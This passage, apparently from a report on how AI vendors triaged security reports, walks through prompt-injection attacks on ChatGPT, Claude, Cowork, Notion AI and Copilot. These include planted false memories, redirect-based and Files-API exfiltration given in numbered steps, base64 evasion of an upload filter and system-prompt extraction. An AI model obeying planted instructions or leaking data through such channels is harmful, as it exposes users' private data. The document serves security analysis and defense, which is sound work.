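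Suppose the supplier in the earlier example, instead of seeking Dana's price limit, uses its quote to plant a memory in her assistant that her company prefers this supplier's machines. A month later, Dana asks the assistant to compare offers from three manufacturers. No data leaves her account, but the supplier has influenced advice in a conversation that does not include its quote. Without the assistant, the supplier could praise its own machine in the quote but could not edit Dana's record of her own preferences.

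Companies now try something similar. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found about 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft found that the results varied between assistants and over time, so its count includes attempts that may have failed. It still treated the practice as a security threat and gave organizations search queries for detecting it.

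OpenAI has not explained why it fixed the leak but not the memory writes. Practical differences between the two may have contributed. A leak produces clear evidence, because private text appears in an attacker's server log. OpenAI also already had a fix for the leak, url_safe, which the web application used. A false memory is harder to tell from a language model's ordinary errors, and vendors mostly respond to those with a notice that AI makes mistakes. Nobody can recall a leaked conversation either, whereas the user can see and delete a memory.

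These differences could justify fixing the leak first, but they do not make integrity a lesser security property in principle. For instance, the Windows boundary between users protects data against unauthorized changes as well as unauthorized reading.

OpenAI did not always accept reports of leaked data. In June 2024, Schwartzman's *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* showed that pasted text could make ChatGPT reveal details such as the user's age through its choice of web addresses to open. Schwartzman reported the leak through Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty program, and was told that it was not applicable. OpenAI's handling of Rehberger's two reports fits a distinction between leaked chats and false memories, but OpenAI did not apply that distinction consistently.

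Treating the two harms separately also left half of the June attack usable. In October 2024, a month after the fix, Rehberger told OpenAI that he had planted another memory through a GitHub page. As he recounts in *AI Domination*, the memory made ChatGPT return to GitHub for new instructions whenever the user started a conversation. To get data out, he used a Microsoft cloud storage domain that url_safe accepted, where anyone can rent an account and read its access logs. He again recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory.

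Some of these url_safe gaps were still open in 2025, when Rehberger used one to extract a user's recent chat history. He wrote in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that he had repeatedly asked OpenAI about the fix over the previous month and received no update.

### Accidents and adversaries

Language models also create false memories without an attacker. Rehberger noted in May 2024 that ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random because of hallucination, the tendency of models to produce unfounded output. He made a similar point about the chat history leak in 2025, saying that the model could in principle trigger it by itself but that an attacker using prompt injection was the more likely cause.

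The safety label leaves out the attacker's ability to adapt. If ChatGPT misunderstands a user and remembers the wrong favorite food, OpenAI can reasonably ask how often this happens and try to make it rarer. But an attacker chooses the false memory for its effect, tests different wordings and uses the ones that work, as Rehberger did when ChatGPT refused his usual web page text.

A low failure rate therefore offers less protection against an attacker than it seems to. Suppose a planted instruction succeeds only 5% of the time, and an attacker places it in 50 documents that a user's assistant will read. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

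1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The attacker would have a 92% chance of planting the memory. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a wording that fails once may keep failing, but the attacker can vary it.

Asking the user before each save would help with false memories from both accidents and attacks, because a user who notices that an entry is wrong can reject it whatever its cause.

### The best case for OpenAI's label

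OpenAI sensibly sent such reports to the people who train its models, because they were the ones who could make ChatGPT less likely to follow instructions in a document. The safety form was meant to supply them with examples. Their work had some effect. Rehberger's usual web page attacks failed against ChatGPT in May 2024, and the page he had prepared for the June demonstration stopped working in July.

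He then found a new wording that worked, which supports another part of OpenAI's case. A bounty program pays for individual flaws, but an attacker can reword an injection endlessly, so paying for every version would produce many reports of the same weakness. A model that resists injection more often also protects every feature, whereas a rule for the memory tool protects only memory.

Restricting what ChatGPT can save would also have drawbacks. A new employee might upload a work schedule and ask ChatGPT to remember the shifts, which it could not do if it refused to save anything after reading outside text. If it asked for approval every time, it would interrupt people often, and they might stop reading the question. OpenAI has since made this argument about warnings for web links. The May report, taken alone, showed no theft of data. The user was notified of each change, could undo it, and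 could turn the feature off.

This is a good reason to involve model researchers and perhaps to assign a low severity rating, but a weaker reason to say that no security vulnerability existed. The training had not protected images or connected documents, and it had only partly protected web pages. The "Memory updated" notice appeared after the change, too late for a user whose memories a document had just deleted. OpenAI could have treated the model's obedience as a research problem and also required users to approve saves that followed outside text, which would have taken the employee with the schedule one click.

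### Memory attacks in 2025

By the end of 2024 OpenAI had put a stronger barrier between web pages and memory. The security company Tenable describes it in *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report on seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. When a user asked about a web page, ChatGPT passed the request to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. This model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. Instructions on a page could still take control of it, but they could not make it reveal private information or change the user's memories.

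Tenable used SearchGPT's answer to get around the separation. An attacker leaves a comment under a blog post, and the user asks ChatGPT to summarize the post. SearchGPT reads the comment and, as instructed, ends its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT then reads the summary as part of its own conversation and saves the memory. The attacker could hide the added instructions from the user because a display fault kept ChatGPT's website from showing certain text on the opening line of a code block.

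The planted memory could leak data in every later reply. The url_safe check always accepted bing.com addresses, and Bing gives each site it lists a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the site. Tenable had Bing list one page for each letter, then made ChatGPT load the forwarding addresses in the order that spelled out the data. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on ChatGPT 4o and confirmed that several of its other attacks also worked on ChatGPT 5.

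Tenable had difficulty submitting the memory finding. According to the timeline in its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI's support staff repeatedly sent the company to Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not use. An OpenAI employee then accepted the report by email on December 30, 2024. Tenable asked for a status update six times between January and mid-March, and the timeline records no answer. The flaw was unpatched when Tenable published the advisory, which rated it medium severity. Tenable's separate advisory on Bing links, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), also listed no fix. By November Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven weaknesses, but it did not say whether memory injection was one of those fixed.

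Bugcrowd handled Radware's report differently. Radware submitted its attack on September 26, 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced it and forwarded it to OpenAI four days later. By then, ChatGPT enforced its rule on connectors and also refused to open an attacker's web address stored in a memory. Radware found that files shared by the user could still cause ChatGPT to save memories, and that the connector rule worked in only one direction, since ChatGPT could read a memory first and use a connector afterward. An attacker could therefore plant a memory instructing ChatGPT to begin each reply by opening a particular email from the attacker, which contained the instructions and addresses for leaking data.

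Radware also used a planted memory to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No data had to leave the account. OpenAI fixed the reported vulnerability on December 16. It is unclear from Radware's timeline whether the fix covered memory writes from files or only the ways to send data out.

### OpenAI's rule for web addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI published a technical paper on how it now guards against data exfiltration through web addresses, and summarized it in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Under the basic rule, ChatGPT may automatically load an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the address is unknown, ChatGPT looks for another source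 or shows the user a warning before opening it.

The rule checks the complete address because approving whole sites had proved unreliable. OpenAI's example is a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere, which is how Tenable had used Bing. ChatGPT may load a public page on an attacker's server, but if the model adds Dana's price limit to the end of the page's address, the result is an address the crawler has never seen.

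Rehberger, reviewing the paper in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, called the rule a significant improvement. He dated the main changes to around August 2025 and said they had stopped his earlier attacks. The same letter-by-letter method could still leak small amounts of data once the crawler had found the attacker's pages. An attacker with 1,296 pages, one for each pair of letters or digits, could extract two characters per request. Rehberger suggested preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a conversation, which would make the method harder to use.

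He also warned that developers elsewhere in OpenAI might not know about the protection and might build features without it, as had happened with the Mac application. Two later findings suggest that gaps remained. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports that on February 3, 2026, six days after OpenAI's post, ChatGPT 5.2 requested an address containing an invented birthday from the researchers' server. The crawler should not have encountered that address before, but the test does not show why ChatGPT opened it. The paper documents one successful leak and gives no success rate for the full attack.

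OpenAI later added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the setting as a defense against the "final stage" of data theft by prompt injection. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code, which OpenAI had already patched, had allowed chats to leak despite the setting.

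By 2026, OpenAI called the defense against such leaks an "ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". Its 2023 rules had kept model safety issues out of the security program partly because they lacked a direct fix. OpenAI now accepted that a problem without a permanent fix could still belong to security, at least when private data was leaving an account. OpenAI states in its post that the rule for web addresses does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The rule also does not restrict memory writes, because ChatGPT can save a memory without loading an address.

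### Whether untrusted content can still write memories

When Radware tested ChatGPT in September 2025, files could still be used to write to its memory. OpenAI's December fix may have closed that route. Later experiments indicate that the models themselves remain easy to manipulate, so protection depends heavily on the surrounding application.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this in a research setting that imitated the memory tools of commercial assistants. They describe memory with two equations:

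M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here M is the set of existing memories and U is the user's request with any attached document. W selects new memories, which the application adds to M to make M′. In a later conversation with a new request U′, R retrieves relevant memories and G writes the reply y. An attack succeeds if W selects a false memory, R later retrieves it, and y serves the attacker's purpose.

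The team hid instructions in material such as news articles, legal filings and code, using 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Resistance varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence its later actions. Once a model had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. These figures show that a recent OpenAI model offered almost no resistance in this setting, but not how often the attack would succeed against ChatGPT itself, where OpenAI can add filters and restrictions. In July 2026, Pal reported GhostWriter, another attack that planted false memories in AI agents, in *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*.

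Untrusted content can therefore probably still write ChatGPT memories by some route, although the direct evidence from the product ends in late 2025. Before adding W's selections to M in the first equation, the application could show the user the proposed memories and ask for approval, regardless of how the model chose them. This would also cover the promotional buttons that Microsoft found. A prompt from one of those buttons reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a rule that blocks saves only after the assistant has read outside text could miss it.

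## Reports closed at first review: Claude, Notion and a ChatGPT data leak

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger reported a data leak in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic closed the report, saying it concerned model safety, much the same answer OpenAI had given him about false memories. Five days later Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and attributed the closure to its process. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, said in January 2026 that a contractor had handled a report before it reached the company. In 2026 OpenAI also reopened a report of a ChatGPT data leak that a reviewer had closed as not reproducible.

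If these were clerical mistakes, they reveal little about what the vendors considered a security flaw. But a reviewer had to choose each label, which is hard to do correctly without working out whether and how private data reached someone else.

### How Claude uploaded files to an attacker's account

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Shortly before Rehberger's report, Anthropic allowed this code to make network requests. By default, the code could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mainly sites that supply software packages.

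Rehberger noticed that the first address on the list was api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's services. Every customer's programs use the same address, and the API key sent with a request determines which account the request affects. The Files API, one of these services, stores uploaded files in that account. Rehberger used this to build the attack he describes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

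1. The user asks Claude to summarize a document from the attacker. The document contains instructions for Claude and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions, looks up the user's last conversation and writes it to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to the Files API with the attacker's key.
4. The network filter finds the address on its list and lets the request through.
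5. The file appears in the attacker's account.

The attacker deliberately supplies an API key for their own account so that Claude can upload a file to it. Customers normally keep such keys secret because they give access to the account. Each upload can carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in an image URL.

Attackers had collected data through approved sites before, as in the Superhuman leak, but in Claude's case the vendor's own service received it.

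### The closure and its reversal

Rehberger submitted his report through HackerOne on October 25. An hour later he received a reply that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" under the program's policy and that it was a model safety issue. Anthropic contacted him after he published the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. On October 30 he added to his post that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that the report had been wrongly closed, which he attributed to a "process hiccup".

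The reasoning behind the closure seems to have been:

1. The program's rules exclude model safety issues.
2. An attack that works by getting Claude to follow a stranger's instructions is a model safety issue.
3. Therefore the report is out of scope.

The second premise has the same fault as OpenAI's argument about memory, because it describes only the model's part in the attack. The filter was ordinary software and would have allowed the upload whether Claude had followed an attacker's document, made a mistake or obeyed a careless user.

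Anthropic has since published evidence for this view in *How we contain Claude across products*. In a February 2026 exercise, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude followed the prompt's instructions and sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Training Claude to follow its user's wishes didn't help, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as a block on the outgoing request, would have worked.

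To apply a rule about model safety issues, a reviewer has to decide whether a report describes one, which takes some understanding of the attack. The closure therefore involved more judgment than the phrase "process hiccup" suggests. A reviewer could see within an hour that the report involved injected text, but would have had to read more closely to see that the filter accepted a stranger's key. Rehberger does not identify the reviewer, so the error may have been Anthropic's or HackerOne's.

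Anthropic gave a more informative refusal in March 2026, when the security company Armadin reported a sandbox escape in another Claude product. Anthropic answered that the attacker would already need to be able to run code on the victim's computer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Outsiders may disagree with that reason, but they can at least test it by asking what the attacker gains from the escape.

### The same flaw in Claude Cowork

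Anthropic had accepted the report but had not yet fixed the flaw everywhere. In January 2026 it released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same upload in Cowork. PromptArmor described the flaw Rehberger found as "acknowledged but not remediated". Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to the demonstration on January 14, 76 days after Anthropic had told Rehberger his report was valid.

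In PromptArmor's test, the user connected a folder of confidential real estate files and uploaded a Word document that posed as a skill, a file that teaches Claude how to do a task. The document contained instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked for an analysis, Claude uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's account. The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve the upload.

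PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's weaker models. In a separate test with a different document, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route, although it was known to resist injection better. PromptArmor did not report success rates, but the two tests show that a stronger model did not reliably make up for the gap in the filter.

The flaw had also become more serious. In October, the attacker could take earlier conversations and other data available to Claude's chat product. With Cowork, the attacker could also take anything the user kept in the connected folder. Anthropic had built Cowork in a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. That haste may be why a known flaw carried over, though this is a guess.

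### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first stressed that users should watch what Cowork did. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that by January 16 the company had also confirmed plans to update Cowork's virtual machine (the simulated computer in which its code runs) and the way it interacts with the API.

Anthropic later explained the fix in its post on containment. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine. This program intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token. If injected text supplies the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. Rehberger had recommended a similar restriction in October, suggesting that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

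The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish between an upload from a hijacked Cowork session and one from the attacker's own program. Both arrive at the right address with a valid key.

Anthropic also stopped treating its list of approved addresses as a set of safe destinations. It now regards each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving an address approves everything a program can do there. In the same post, it wrote that its custom proxy had broken in its "most consequential incident", which appears to be this one. If so, the company later attached great importance to a type of flaw that its bounty program had first dismissed within an hour.

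On May 30, Willison (2026) described Anthropic's post as just published, so the repair came between mid-January and late May. The post does not give a more exact date or mention whether the company made the same change in Claude's chat product, where Rehberger had found the flaw. The proxy closes only one exfiltration channel. On its help page about using Cowork safely, Anthropic warns that isolating Claude's code does not limit what Claude can read or do through connected apps.

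### Why Notion's approval prompt did not protect the data

Notion AI can edit a user's documents on request. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes how a job applicant's resume could make the assistant leak an employer's hiring notes.

1. The user uploads a resume that contains hidden instructions and asks Notion AI to update the notes on the candidate.
2. Notion AI collects the text of the hiring tracker, adds it to a web address on the attacker's server, and inserts that address into the tracker as an image.
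3. Notion saves the edit, and the user's browser requests the image. The attacker's server logs the address with the text in it.
4. Notion warns the user about an untrusted site and asks for approval.

The attacker's server receives the request before the user reads the approval question, so refusing may keep the image out of the document but doesn't prevent the leak. An approval step can stop a leak only if the application waits for the answer before it contacts the outside server. In PromptArmor's test, the leaked text included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

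Notion also used a language model to scan uploaded files for malicious instructions. PromptArmor focused on how the data left rather than on getting past the scan. It noted that an injection could cause the scanning model to classify a file as safe, or arrive through a web page, which Notion did not appear to scan.

PromptArmor reported the flaw through HackerOne on December 24, 2025. It received an acknowledgment that day with a request for a different write-up, which it sent at once. On December 29 it learned that the report had been labeled "Not Applicable". It published its findings on January 7. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and explained that HackerOne's team had triaged the report before it reached Notion. That night Notion released a fix, which it confirmed to PromptArmor on January 8.

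PromptArmor quotes only the label from the December closure, so readers can't examine the reviewer's reasoning. The reviewer may have seen the approval prompt and assumed it came before the edit, but nothing PromptArmor published confirms this.

The explanation about HackerOne suits Notion because it shifts the blame to a contractor, and it is public only through PromptArmor. But the speed of the repair makes it believable. If Notion's engineers had studied the flaw in December and judged it harmless, they would have had less reason to change the product within hours of publication, although the publicity also gave them a reason. In either case, the report was closed in Notion's name. PromptArmor at first wrote that Notion had rejected it, because a researcher cannot easily tell who is answering.

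PromptArmor found a second leak, this one in Notion Mail, whose drafting assistant could load images from outside servers. If a user asked for an email based on a trusted page and an untrusted one, text from the trusted page could leak. This attack could expose less data than the first because the assistant seemed to use only sources that the user named. Notion told PromptArmor about a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor's account does not mention one for Mail.

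### An apparent leak between ChatGPT users

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, sent to OpenAI through Bugcrowd. He was using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose when it produced what looked like a stranger's medical information. The report's title used the term "prompt injection", but the incident involved none. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible, saying it lacked the information needed to repeat the result, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a related report, which the program marked as a duplicate, and then a more urgent one.

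OpenAI reopened the case after a wider internal review confirmed a technical fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the fault, gave the report the program's highest priority rating and paid Uzonyi $2,000.

This is Uzonyi's account, and it is inconsistent about what OpenAI confirmed. In his abstract, he writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was another user's. Later he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained any personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. The rating and the repair show that OpenAI found a serious fault, but not that a real patient's records leaked.

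### What a failed reproduction can show

A language model can invent a convincing medical record, complete with dates and diagnostic codes, for a patient who never existed. If a fault in ChatGPT showed one user another user's real record in the chat, it might look no different from an invented one.

A reviewer who enters the same prompt again will probably see nothing unusual, whether the model invented the record or a fault exposed a real one. An invented record will have different details next time, and a real one will reappear only when the same conditions recur. Uzonyi suggests two possible faults but could not test either. OpenAI's servers may have reused temporary data from one user's request while answering another's, or a search of uploaded files may have reached files outside the user's account.

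Suppose a real leak would recur once in every 1,000 attempts and the reviewer tries ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

If the record was invented, the reviewer would almost certainly not see it again. Ten failed attempts to reproduce it are therefore almost equally likely under both explanations, and should lower the reviewer's odds of a real leak by only about 1%. "Not reproducible" may accurately describe those attempts, but here it is very weak evidence against the report.

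Searching OpenAI's stored data for the text would be much more informative. Uzonyi recommends sending reports of exposed personal data to someone who can run this search before closing them. He also argues that detailed and consistent personal data should prompt the search. Such detail is a good reason to search, but it proves little by itself because models generate it easily.

Prompt injection attacks can also be hard to reproduce. Rehberger's attack on Claude worked the first time and then failed for a while, because Claude treated the API key in the document as suspicious. It worked again after he surrounded the upload code with harmless code. If an attack works one time in five, a reviewer who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

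For an injection, however, the vendor can remove chance from the test by trying the exfiltration channel without the model. Anthropic's staff could have run the upload code in the sandbox with a key from a second account. A filter that checks only the address would have let the upload through every time. Notion could have inserted an outside image as an AI edit and checked whether the browser requested it before the user answered the prompt.

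### What a contractor can and cannot check

Notion's arrangement is common. More than 85% of HackerOne's programs use its managed triage service, according to Prins's *Beyond the Noise*. HackerOne advertises in *Hai Triage* that the service filters out false positives and findings it cannot reproduce, using information about the program and patterns from earlier reports. Those patterns are a good guide to familiar flaws, but are less reliable for an attack that passes through a language model and a feature released a few weeks earlier.

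Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* explains why reviewers need to know the product. Elastic makes search and data analysis software, and many reports it receives describe features that work as designed. For example, several of its features send requests to other servers, but such a request is a vulnerability only if it bypasses a security control or if someone without administrator rights can trigger one they should not be able to make. A reviewer who does not know this may accept a harmless report or dismiss a serious one.

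Lack of inside knowledge does not excuse the three closures equally.

| Report | Label | What would have settled it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, October 2025 | Out of scope | Whether the filter passes an upload made with another customer's key | Anyone with two Anthropic accounts |
| Notion AI, December 2025 | Not applicable | Whether the browser requests the image before the user answers | Anyone with a Notion account and a web server |
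| ChatGPT, 2026 | Not reproducible | Whether the text matches another user's data | OpenAI |

HackerOne could have tested the Notion attack from outside. A contractor without access to OpenAI's systems could only pass on the ChatGPT report or close it. Passing it on was safer, because the person who could answer the question had not yet seen the report.

### The case for strict intake

Reviewers who close reports quickly often have good reason. curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, received so many fabricated reports that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in May 2025 that he had not seen one valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report about a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on February 1, 2026. Reports have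 since become much better, but many still arrive, and each takes hours or days to assess.

Large companies face the same pressure. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. According to those figures, Microsoft now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw does not exist. At the current rate, that comes to 2,400 hours a month, or full-time work for about 15 engineers.

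Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.

Given these figures, it is reasonable to ask researchers for clear evidence, and some wrong closures are inevitable. The figures are a weaker defense of the Claude and Notion decisions, which came before the worst of the surge. Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the doubling of report volume across the industry to February 2026. Rehberger's and PromptArmor's claims could also be tested in a way that a fabricated report would fail. A reviewer could put an invented secret in a test account, run the attack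 and check whether the secret reached the attacker.

Ellis argues that rejecting a real report does much more harm than accepting a false one, which wastes an hour. A wrongful rejection leaves the flaw in place and teaches the researcher that reporting is not worth the effort, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. He still thinks it is no longer practical to give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt.

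How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. If a vendor spends one more hour on every rejected report of a data leak, and one in 200 proves real, it spends 200 extra hours for each flaw it finds. That could be worthwhile for Anthropic, whose unrepaired flaw spread to a new product with access to people's files, but a small volunteer project could hardly spare the time.

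Limiting the number of reports takes less work, but it applies regardless of what a report contains. Apple capped how many reports each researcher could have open at once. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how the cap blocked a report from the security company Bynario about a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

Elastic's automated triage system reads each report it receives, at a cost of about $2, and its recommendations matched those of human engineers in 85% of 764 past cases. A person at Elastic makes the final decision, but the system receives only reports that have passed screening by HackerOne's own AI. Agreement with past decisions is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If Notion had tested such a system on its reports at the start of January 2026, rejecting PromptArmor's report would have counted as correct.

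## Microsoft Copilot and the argument that no boundary was crossed

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published several findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft, following published criteria, had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. Microsoft said the behavior crossed no security boundary and affected only the session of the person who caused it. In 2025 and 2026 the company accepted and fixed other Copilot flaws that let an outsider take someone else's email and files.

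### What Russell reported

Russell counted four issues, but a blog post on the dispute by the company TecnetOne lists them under three headings, perhaps because the first covers both direct and indirect injection.

- **The system prompt.** Injected text made Copilot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that Microsoft gives the model.
- **The upload filter.** Copilot refuses certain types of file. Russell encoded a restricted file in base64 and uploaded the result as plain text, which he could turn back into the original file during the session.
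- **The sandbox.** Russell ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

Base64 represents the contents of any file with 64 ordinary characters. Each character stands for 6 bits, so four characters carry three bytes (24 bits), and the encoded text is about a third longer than the original. A filter that checks file types classifies it only as a text document.

Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026). According to TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that no defined security boundary had been crossed, the impact stayed within the user's own session, and nobody had gained unauthorized data or higher privileges.

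Russell pointed out that Claude had refused the same inputs. He was answering people who attributed Copilot's behavior to a general limitation of language models, and his reply is fair because Microsoft could presumably block what Anthropic blocks. But Microsoft's stated reasons did not depend on that limitation. Claude's refusals suggest that the behavior was avoidable, but they do not show whether it gave anyone something they should not have had.

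### Microsoft's criteria for AI vulnerabilities

In *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, and rates its severity by what the attacker achieves and how much the victim has to do.

| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, with no action by the victim | Critical |
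| The same, but the victim must click at least once | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | None given |

Microsoft describes the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. It assesses harmful content, such as hate speech or election misinformation, separately and does not give it a severity rating.

The own-session argument depends on the words "another user". Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the rules for the consumer version of Copilot, more directly excludes injections with no security impact "on users other than the attacker". It also excludes attempts to leak the system prompt. Microsoft last listed a change to these exclusions in September 2025, so it did not write them in response to the January dispute.

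Step by step, the argument is:

1. A vulnerability lets someone obtain data or powers that a security boundary denies them.
2. Russell's demonstrations affected only the session of the user who ran them.
3. Users are entitled to everything in their own sessions.
4. Therefore the demonstrations revealed no vulnerability.

The first premise is similar to asking what the attacker gains, and it is reasonable. If a user persuades Copilot to write something rude in a private chat, nobody else is worse off.

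The second premise needs care when a report involves indirect injection. A researcher with one test account plays both attacker and victim, so everything happens in one session. In real use, a stranger would write the document and someone else would open it. A reviewer therefore has to ask who wrote the text that caused the effect, as well as whose session it happened in.

The third premise fails if a session contains something the user should not have, such as a password that a developer left in the system prompt or another customer's files on the same machine.

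### Reading the system prompt

Microsoft states in its criteria that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". A user who reads Copilot's general instructions learns how Microsoft told it to behave, but nothing about other customers. If the user instead gets Copilot to reveal another user's confidential input, Microsoft rates that as Important.

Indirect injection adds little here. If the supplier's quote makes Dana's assistant print its system prompt, only Dana sees the text. The supplier would need an exfiltration channel to get it, and anyone with such a channel would gain more by taking Dana's price limit.

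TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, also holds that exposure of a system prompt is not inherently a vulnerability. The risk comes from putting sensitive data in the prompt or using it to enforce security rules. Attackers can often infer the rules anyway from the assistant's responses.

A developer who puts a database password in a system prompt has therefore made a mistake before anyone extracts it. The remedy is to change the password and store the new one where the model can't read it. An instruction such as "show salaries only to managers" is also a weak safeguard. Injected text may get the model to ignore it whether or not the attacker has read it, so ordinary code should check who is asking.

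When Microsoft (2023) introduced the criteria, it classed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on the data exposed. That rule matched OWASP's distinction better than the current one does. Read literally, the current wording would let a reviewer close a report of prompt extraction even if the prompt contained a working password. It also fits poorly where an application adds personal data to the hidden instructions, as ChatGPT does with saved memories.

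Neither TecnetOne nor HackingPassion mentions a secret in the prompt Russell obtained. If it contained none, Microsoft was right to say he gained no unauthorized access, even though its general rule is too broad.

### Evading the upload filter

A user's gain from evading the filter depends on whom the filter protects. If Microsoft blocks some formats because Copilot handles them badly, a user who gets around the block risks only a poor answer. But a filter can also protect the vendor's servers from files that exploit flaws in the programs that open them. In that case the filter is meant to stop the user, so it is no defense that the user was working in their own session.

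TecnetOne writes that Copilot restricts file types for security reasons, but doesn't specify them. It reports that the file in Russell's test was rebuilt and analyzed, but not that it damaged a server or reached another customer. On that evidence, the demonstrated gain is small.

Microsoft's answer is still incomplete, since its criteria for Windows cover security features as well as boundaries. The statement that no boundary was crossed leaves open whether Microsoft regards the filter as a security feature and, if so, what the filter is supposed to prevent.

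There may be a good explanation. A file-type filter can hardly stop people from sending the same contents as text, so Microsoft would be unwise to depend on it. Opening every file in a sandbox, where a malicious one can do little harm, would be much safer.

### Running commands in the sandbox

A user who runs commands in Copilot's sandbox gains the use of a temporary computer, but Copilot already provides much of that use when it runs code on request.

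Eye Security's researchers had also explored the sandbox, and found that after many commands Copilot complied more readily and would even pack whole folders for download. Whether this matters depends on what the folders contain. An attacker would gain little from system files that come with every copy of the sandbox, but could gain a great deal from a key to another service.

Russell would have had a strong case if his commands had reached another customer's data or Microsoft's internal network. TecnetOne describes the environment as isolated and reports no escape from it. Microsoft's argument therefore holds for this finding, as long as the isolation works.

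### Three leaks that Microsoft accepted

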